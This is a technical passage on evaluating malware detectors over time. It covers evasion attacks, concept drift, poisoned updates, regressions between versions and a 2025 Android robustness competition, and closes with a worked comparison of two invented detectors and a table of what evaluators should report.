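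Whether the defence is worth that drop in $D$ depends on $q$, the share of malware authors who use the attack. The unprotected detector has a $D$ of $70.3 \times (1-q)$ percent and the protected one $57.5 \times (1-0.121q)$ percent. The two are equal when $q$ is about 20%. If fewer authors than that use PGD, the protected detector catches less malware than the unprotected one. The estimate is rough because the ASRs come from the common malware set.

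Training on newer malware modified by MalGuise cut that attack's ASR to 5.1% with almost no loss of TPR, and lengthened each update only from about 15 minutes to 46. Modifying the older malware as well took more than 18 hours. A defender who updates once a month could spare the time but could not accept a fall in TPR to 31.3%.

Neither kind of training gave reliable protection against the other attack. PGD evaded both MalGuise-trained detectors every time. MalGuise's ASR was 10.2% to 15.0% against the DART-trained detectors and 12.9% against the unprotected detector, differences that are small compared with the standard deviations between months of 7 to 14 points. Li and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, combining detectors trained against different attacks and flagging a program if any of them does. Two detectors with an FPR of 1% each could have a combined FPR of up to 2%, so the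 evaluator would have to recalibrate the combination before comparing it with a single detector.

The 5.1% here is higher than *REPLICANT*'s 0.6%, but it is better evidence of robustness because MalGuise searched for new changes against each hardened version. However, it covers only one attack, which makes one kind of change. Li and colleagues also generated the evasions for training by attacking the unprotected detector once, so further rounds of attack and retraining might lower the ASR more.

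### Does the feature-space figure describe a real threat?

PGD's ASR of 100% shows that the detector's decisions are fragile, but it does not show that malware authors can exploit that fragility, so it is not necessarily more alarming than an ASR of 13%. PGD modifies the image that the detector reads, not the program, and nothing in the attack ensures that a working Windows program could produce the modified image. Small changes spread over a whole file would probably break its code. Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a successful feature-space attack is necessary for a problem-space attack but not sufficient.

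PGD is not a worst case for real attacks either. It can alter every pixel, but none by more than 8 intensity levels. A program edit can change a few regions of the image completely and leave the rest untouched. MalGuise therefore makes some changes that exceed PGD's limit, and it cannot make most of the changes that PGD does. This probably explains why training against one attack did not help against the other.

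The two attacks also differ in their access to the detector, since PGD uses its weights and MalGuise uses only its score. The gap between 100% and 13% could come from the kind of change, the level of access, or both. An attack that edits real programs with full access to the detector would separate these two effects, and would be a more useful worst case than PGD.

The 13% may also understate how vulnerable AdvDA is. Li and colleagues tested their copy of MalGuise against MalConv, where more than 90% of the malware evaded detection, so the copy was working. They think AdvDA resists the attack because its image network was first trained on ordinary photographs and responds mainly to large patterns, which local edits barely change. If so, the detector's score gives the attack little guidance, and an attack designed for image-based detectors might do much better. A defender should treat the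 13% as a result for this attack only, and should look for stronger attacks because of the 100%.

### When analysts review unusual programs

Some defenders pair a classifier with a drift detector, which looks for programs unlike those in the training data and refers them to analysts. Malware that the classifier passes as benign may still be caught in review. Yang, Lie and Papernot therefore count an attack as successful only if the program gets past both. In their setup, analysts inspect the $k$ most unusual programs of the month and recognise any malware among them. If $u(z)$ measures how unusual a program is and $c_k$ is the score of the $k$-th most unusual program that month, a modified program $T(z)$ succeeds when

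$$f(T(z)) < \tau \quad \text{and} \quad u(T(z)) < c_k.$$

They usually set $k$ to 500, which is about 8% of the test month in BODMAS, their Windows dataset, and 12% in their Android dataset from AndroZoo. Analysts who picked 500 programs at random would catch about the same share of the evasions, so these percentages serve as a baseline.

The attacker knows a tenth of the training data, uses it to train a surrogate model, and finds one set of feature changes to apply to all malware. In BODMAS, the attacker may alter only 17 of the 2,381 features, because changing the others could break the program. In the Android data, the attacker may add any feature. The experiments tested these changes in feature space, without building modified programs.

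Against the classifier alone, larger changes generally worked better. On BODMAS, the ASR was 77.7% when each feature could move by a quarter of its range and 100% when it could move across the whole range. On Android, adding 50 features gave an ASR of 72.1%, and adding 500 gave 98.9%. These figures are for a surrogate of the same type as the classifier.

When analysts reviewed the programs flagged by a drift detector, the largest change to a program was not always the most successful. CADE, one of the drift detectors tested, compresses each program to a short list of numbers and measures its distance from typical benign software and typical malware. Beyond a certain size, the attacker's changes made programs look benign to the classifier but unlike anything in the training data, so CADE referred more of them to analysts and the overall success rate fell.

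Large changes computed on an ordinary classifier did better against the other drift detector, Transcendent (the method of Barbero and colleagues, not the dataset of the same name), than against CADE. This is because Transcendent measures how well a program fits its predicted class by its distance from the boundary between the classes. A heavily modified program can be far on the benign side, and so appear to fit the benign class well, even if it resembles no real benign software. An evaluator therefore can't assume that adding review reduces an attack's success by some standard amount, because the effect depends on how the drift detector measures whether a program is unusual.

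The success criterion assesses each modified program as if it arrived alone. Yang and colleagues attacked all the malware in the initial training set, over 4,500 programs in each dataset, and compared each program's score with a cutoff taken from an ordinary month. If 2,000 had scored above the cutoff, all of them would have counted as caught, although analysts could inspect only 500. To test a large campaign, the evaluator should add the modified programs to the month's stream, rank everything together and count as caught only the malware that analysts reach. The review also takes analysts' time when there is no attack, so the evaluator should report how many benign programs they inspect.

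### Attacks on the update itself

Programs that analysts review often become training data for the next update, which an attacker can exploit. Yang and colleagues simulate an attacker who submits benign programs containing the same changes that the attacker later makes to malware. The analysts correctly label these programs as benign, and the updated detector may learn to treat the changes as a sign that a program is benign. This is a poisoning attack because it alters the training data. The table compares the ASR against the original classifier with the ASR after a poisoned update, again leaving out review.

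| Data and permitted change | Original classifier | After a poisoned update |
|---|---|---|
| BODMAS, a quarter of each feature's range | 77.7% | 85.5% |
| BODMAS, the whole range | 100% | 100% |
| Android, 50 features | 72.1% | 87.8% |
| Android, 500 features | 98.9% | 99.98% |

Poisoning helped most when the attacker could make only small changes, since attacks with large changes hardly needed it. With a different surrogate, a small network of the kind that CADE uses, the ASR on BODMAS with the smallest changes fell from 78.5% to 73.7% after poisoning. Retraining alters a detector in many ways and could account for part of the difference in each row, so the evaluator needs a control that applies the same update with the same number of unpoisoned benign programs.

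The experiment is also close to a worst case for the defender, because every program added in the update comes from the attacker (1,000 for BODMAS and 4,000 for Android). A real attacker would compete with other submitters for a place in the training set.

More poisoned programs could reduce the overall success rate once review was included. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of CADE's network to tell similar programs apart. They argue that as the number of poisoned programs grows, the network pushes them away from typical benign software, and the attacker's malware moves with them. Their measurements only partly support this. As the number of poisoned programs rose from 100 to 1,000, the average distance increased from 1.15 to 2.33 for one pairing of networks on BODMAS, but changed little or fell for others.

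### Robustness lost in an update

A new version of a detector can have a lower attack success rate (ASR) than the old one and still be easier for some malware to evade. Suppose an evaluator attacks 100 malicious programs that both versions detect.

| | New version resists the attack | Attack evades the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version resists the attack | 55 | 10 |
| Attack evades the old version | 20 | 15 |

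The ASR falls from 35% to 25%, but ten programs that could not evade the old version can evade the new one. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) call these robustness negative flips in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*. Their definition requires the evaluator to run the attack separately against each version. Replaying old evasions would miss these ten programs because the attacker found none for them before the update.

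Attacks that involve random choices need a further check, because some programs will evade the same version of the detector in one run and not in another. These would look like flips even though the detector had not changed. Repeating the attack on the old version shows how many flips to expect by chance.

An update can also make a detector miss unmodified malware that it used to catch. In *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues updated detectors every three months and counted the malware that one version caught and the next one missed. In a dataset of apps from 2017 to 2019, this happened to 3.2% of malware on average when they updated a neural network on new data alone, and to 1.2% when they also kept all the old data. The rate reached 6.4% for a linear classifier with one of the update methods they tested. *Updating Windows Malware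 Detectors* (2024) warns that a version that resists attacks better may likewise misclassify threats that its predecessor handled correctly.

An average can't reveal these losses, because the net change in accuracy is only the difference between gains and losses:

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \text{share newly correct} - \text{share newly wrong}.$$

An update that corrects 4% of predictions and makes 3% wrong raises accuracy by one percentage point, the same as an update that corrects 1% and makes none wrong. The second update would be much less troubling to customers, because the first could let through malware that their antivirus software used to stop.

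Both groups reduce flips by penalising a new version when its outputs differ from the old version's on examples that the old version got right. Ghiani and colleagues cut the neural network's flip rate from 3.2% to 1.1%, with almost no change in TPR. On a second dataset, the flip rate fell from 2.9% to 1.8%, but TPR also fell, from 84.9% to 81.3%. Those tests involved no evasion attack. Angioni and colleagues applied the penalty to attacked examples and found that it preserved more of the old version's robustness than competing methods did, but they tested it only on image classifiers. None of these studies measured robustness negative flips in a malware detector that must also adapt to drift.

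A low flip rate alone does not show that a defender updates well, because a defender who never updates has a flip rate of zero. The evaluator should report the flip rate with the TPR on new malware and the ASR of an adapting attacker. To measure flips over several updates, the evaluator can set aside a fixed collection of older malware that no version of the detector was trained on, attack it again after each update, and record the result for each program.

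## Comparing two detectors: a worked example

A defender choosing between two detectors wants to know which will catch more malware while in service, including malware that attackers have modified. A robustness score and a drift score together don't show this, because the detection rate under attack ($D$) in a given quarter depends on both the true positive rate (TPR) and the attack success rate (ASR) in that quarter. A robustness test usually measures the ASR at one date or over one pooled period, and a drift test measures performance on unmodified programs. According to *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, earlier work had tackled drift and robustness only separately, and *REPLICANT* makes a similar criticism of studies of Android attacks.

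### A competition with separate tracks

The Robust Android Malware Detection Competition, held at the IEEE SaTML conference in April 2025, measured detectors' decay over time and their vulnerability to evasion in different tracks. The organisers, Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues, name these as the two reasons detectors need constant retraining. A team could submit a detector to one track without testing it in the others.

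ELSA, the EU research project behind the competition, supplied 75,000 training apps dated 2017 to 2019. The two attack tracks use 1,250 malicious apps from January 2020 to June 2022, pooled into one test set. In one track the attack changes the apps' feature vectors, and in the other it changes the apps themselves. To qualify for either track, a detector must have a false positive rate (FPR) of at most 1% on a separate set of benign apps. The third track tests drift on unmodified apps from the same 30 months and has no FPR limit.

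*DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) reports the results. Its detector, also called DeepTrust, won the feature-space track. The table shows the detectors with results in all three tracks. SVM-CB is a linear classifier that limits the weight of features whose meaning changes over time, and C-PCT is the update method that Ghiani and colleagues designed to reduce flips.

| Detector | Malware caught, no attack | Caught after up to 100 feature changes | Caught after changes to the app | Drift score (AUT of F1) |
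|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 78.3% | 19.9% | 77.7% | 0.782 |
| SecSVM | 75.4% | 5.4% | 11.7% | 0.771 |
| SVM-CB | 75.4% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 0.760 |
| C-PCT | 59.6% | 0.2% | 35.8% | 0.616 |
| Drebin | 77.3% | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.793 |

Drebin has the best drift score, yet it caught none of the 1,250 malicious apps after the strongest feature-space attack. C-PCT has the worst drift score but was the best official entry against changes to the apps. (DeepTrust did better there but was not an official entry in that track.)

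The attack columns show $D$ averaged over 30 months when every malware author attacks. DeepTrust's 19.9% could mean a steady 20% or a fall from 35% to 5%. Its drift score can't be used to tell which, because that track contains no attacks. The drift track may also smooth out sudden drops, because neighbouring test rounds probably share half of their apps. ELSA sampled 12,500 apps per half-year, while Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues list four rounds of 25,000 apps within five half-years.

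The organisers could recover some of the missing information without a new experiment. Each submission contains a label and a score for every app, and ELSA publishes the apps' dates, so anyone with the submission files could calculate $D$ by quarter. If the malware were spread evenly across quarters, each quarter would have about 125 malicious apps, and a $D$ of 20% would have a 95% interval of roughly 14% to 28%.

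DeepTrust's 77.7% also needs a further test because the competition's attack may be poorly suited to DeepTrust's design. The attack tries many sets of changes, keeps those that lower the detector's score most, and recombines them. DeepTrust passes an app through neural networks in sequence and returns the score of the first one that meets a set condition, so the score can jump when a different network takes over. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues intend this to disrupt a step-by-step search. An attacker who knew about the sequence and targeted each network in turn might succeed much more often.

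### Two invented detectors over four quarters

The numbers in this example are invented. Two detectors, A and B, go into service on the same day and receive no updates. Each quarter, both examine the same 10,000 apps, 1,000 of them malware, and every malware author uses the attack. B has an ASR of 0.50 and an FPR of 0.01 throughout. For each quarter, $D$ is the TPR multiplied by one minus the ASR.

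| Quarter | A: TPR | A: ASR | A: FPR | A: $D$ | B: TPR | B: $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.010 | 0.540 | 0.80 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.015 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.020 | 0.240 | 0.70 | 0.350 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.030 | 0.150 | 0.65 | 0.325 |

In a test at release, A would score better than B on every measure except FPR, where they tie. A catches 140 more malicious apps than B in the first quarter. They catch the same number in the second, and B catches more after that. Over the year, B catches 1,450 malicious apps and A catches 1,305. The average over time (AUT) of $D$ is 0.3625 for B and 0.32 for A.

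Combining separately measured scores would hide most of this difference. Suppose one study measures A's ASR at release (0.40) and another measures its TPR on unmodified malware in the fourth quarter (0.50). A reader who combined them would estimate A's fourth-quarter $D$ as 0.50 × (1 − 0.40) = 0.30, which is twice the true value and close to B's 0.325.

The better choice depends on how long the detector stays in service. Over the first two quarters, A has an AUT of 0.4575 and B has 0.3875. Over three quarters, A's lead is smaller, at 0.3825 to 0.375. A defender who replaces the detector every six months should therefore prefer A, provided each new version ages the same way, while one who keeps it for a year should prefer B.

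### Adding the false alarms

By the fourth quarter, the detectors raise almost the same number of alerts, but A's contain far less malware.

| Fourth quarter, 10% malware | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious apps flagged | 150 | 325 |
| Benign apps flagged | 270 | 90 |
| All alerts | 420 | 415 |
| Precision | 0.36 | 0.78 |

If only 1% of apps were malware, precision would be 0.05 for A and 0.25 for B. An analyst would have to check about 21 of A's alerts to find one malicious app, compared with about four of B's.

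A and B both catch 375 malicious apps in the second quarter, but because A's FPR has risen, it wrongly flags 135 benign apps while B flags only 90. To bring A back to an FPR of 1%, the defender would have to raise its threshold, which can't increase the amount of malware it catches and would probably reduce it. At matched FPRs, B would therefore do at least as well as A in the second quarter and would keep or extend its lead in the third and fourth. Rerunning the attack at A's new threshold would show how large the difference is.

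### If only a tenth of malware authors attack

Few defenders would expect every malware author to use the attack. If attackers modify only a tenth of the malware that each detector would otherwise catch, $q$ is 0.1 and $D$ is TPR × (1 − 0.1 × ASR).

| Quarter | A: $D$ | B: $D$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.864 | 0.760 |
| 2 | 0.713 | 0.713 |
| 3 | 0.564 | 0.665 |
| 4 | 0.465 | 0.618 |
| AUT over the year | 0.647 | 0.689 |

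Both detectors catch much more malware, but the ranking is the same in every quarter and over the year. B's lead over the year is 4.2 points here, and it would be about the same with no attacks. B wins because its TPR falls more slowly over time, while the attack lowers both detectors' TPR by almost the same amount over the year. Someone who saw only the results in which every author attacks might have attributed B's lead to robustness.

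The share of attackers can change the ranking when one detector catches more unmodified malware but loses more of it to the attack. For a single quarter, the two detectors have equal $D$ when

$$q^* = \frac{\text{TPR}_A - \text{TPR}_B}{\text{TPR}_A \times \text{ASR}_A - \text{TPR}_B \times \text{ASR}_B}.$$

The ranking changes only if $q^*$ lies between 0 and 1. In the first quarter of the example, $q^*$ is −2.5, so A is the better choice whatever the share of attackers. If B's ASR were 0.20 instead of 0.50, $q^*$ would be 0.5. A would then be the better choice if fewer than half of the malware authors attacked, and B if more than half did. If an evaluator publishes the TPR and ASR for each period, defenders can make this calculation with their own estimates of $q$.

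### How certain is the ranking?

Each $D$ is estimated from 1,000 malicious apps, so its 95% confidence interval extends about 2 to 3 points on either side. In the third quarter, with every author attacking, A's interval is 21% to 27% and B's is 32% to 38%. With only 100 malicious apps per quarter, the intervals would be 17% to 33% and 26% to 45%, which overlap too much to rank the detectors for that quarter.

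Two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the detectors is real, so the evaluator should also compare the detectors program by program.

An average over time also needs an interval. Over four quarters, the AUT weights the first and last by 1/6 each and the middle two by 1/3 each, so its variance is the sum of the quarterly variances, each multiplied by the square of its weight. The table's intervals for the difference between the detectors are based on this variance and treat the two detectors' errors as independent.

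| Time in service | Leader on AUT | Size of lead | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | A | 7.0 points | 4.0 to 10.0 |
| Nine months | A | 0.75 points | −1.8 to 3.3 |
| One year | B | 4.25 points | 2.1 to 6.4 |

The evaluator can recommend A for six months and B for a year but should not rank them at nine months. In practice, two detectors tend to miss some of the same programs, which would narrow these intervals, but malware families whose variants succeed or fail together would widen them.

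**Random seeds.** The intervals above are based on one trained copy of each detector and one run of the attack. An evaluator should retrain the detectors and any surrogate, and rerun the attack, with several random seeds and report the mean and standard deviation across seeds.

ELSA asks participants to set their random seeds in advance so that others can reproduce their results, but a fixed seed doesn't show how much a result would change with another seed. Drebin leads DeepTrust by 1.1 points in the drift track. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues give only one score for each detector, so we can't tell whether Drebin would still lead if both were retrained with different seeds.

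**Training years.** A detector can also win because its training year happened to suit it. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Out from the TESSERACT*, the earlier version of their study of dataset bias, tested five detectors on recent Google Play apps without attacks. These are the average F1 scores for the two best:

| Training and test years | HCC | MalScan | HCC's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
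| 2021, then 2022 | 0.620 | 0.494 | 0.126 |
| 2022, then 2023 | 0.561 | 0.645 | −0.084 |
| Mean | 0.590 | 0.570 | 0.021 |

Chow and colleagues rank HCC first overall because it has the higher mean and varies less. But HCC's lead over MalScan changed by 0.21 from one year to the next, ten times the average lead. Two years are not enough to show that HCC would beat MalScan in a third.

An evaluator with several seeds and several training years should average over the seeds within each year, calculate one detector's lead over the other in that year, and then check how the lead varies between years. Five seeds in each of three years give three comparisons, not fifteen, because seeds in the same year share the same apps.

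Suppose that B's lead over the whole year of service is 4.25 points for the first training year, 2 for the second and 6 for the third. The mean is 4.1 points, but with only three values, the 95% interval runs from about −0.9 to 9.1. B led in all three years, but testing more years could still change the ranking. Even this interval may be too narrow, since consecutive years often contain some of the same malware families.

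### A reporting table

Tegegn and Rubin (2026) note that studies of Android malware detectors typically report an F1 of around 95%. A single score like that omits nearly everything needed to compare detectors under attack and over time. The table below lists what an evaluator should publish, and readers can use it to check published claims. For the competition, Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues describe the attacker, the permitted changes and the FPR limit, and they give detection rates with and without attacks. They don't break those rates down by period, and they don't report intervals or results for several seeds or training years. Their results are good evidence that DeepTrust resisted the competition's attacks better than its rivals did, but they don't show how long that advantage lasts.

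| Item | What to report | What its absence could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Access, feedback, number of queries, permitted changes and date of materials | A low ASR that comes from a weak attack |
| Modified programs | Share that still work, and the test used | Evasions that can no longer do harm |
| Data | Sources, type of date, labelling threshold and number of families | A detector that recognises an app's market or age instead of malice |
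| Time | Training window, length of test periods and results for each | Training on future programs, or a good average with a poor final period |
| Malware counted | Number attacked, TPR without an attack, and ASR on each detector's own detections and on a common set | Malware that the detector missed without any attack |
| Detection under attack | $D$ in each period for several values of $q$ | A falling ASR while more malware gets through |
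| False alarms | Threshold rule, FPR achieved in each period, and precision at several malware shares | Robustness gained by flagging more benign programs |
| Updates | Order of events, labelling budget and whether the attacker adapts | Resistance to old attacks only |
| Uncertainty | Seeds, training years, and intervals for each period and for the difference between detectors | A ranking due to chance |
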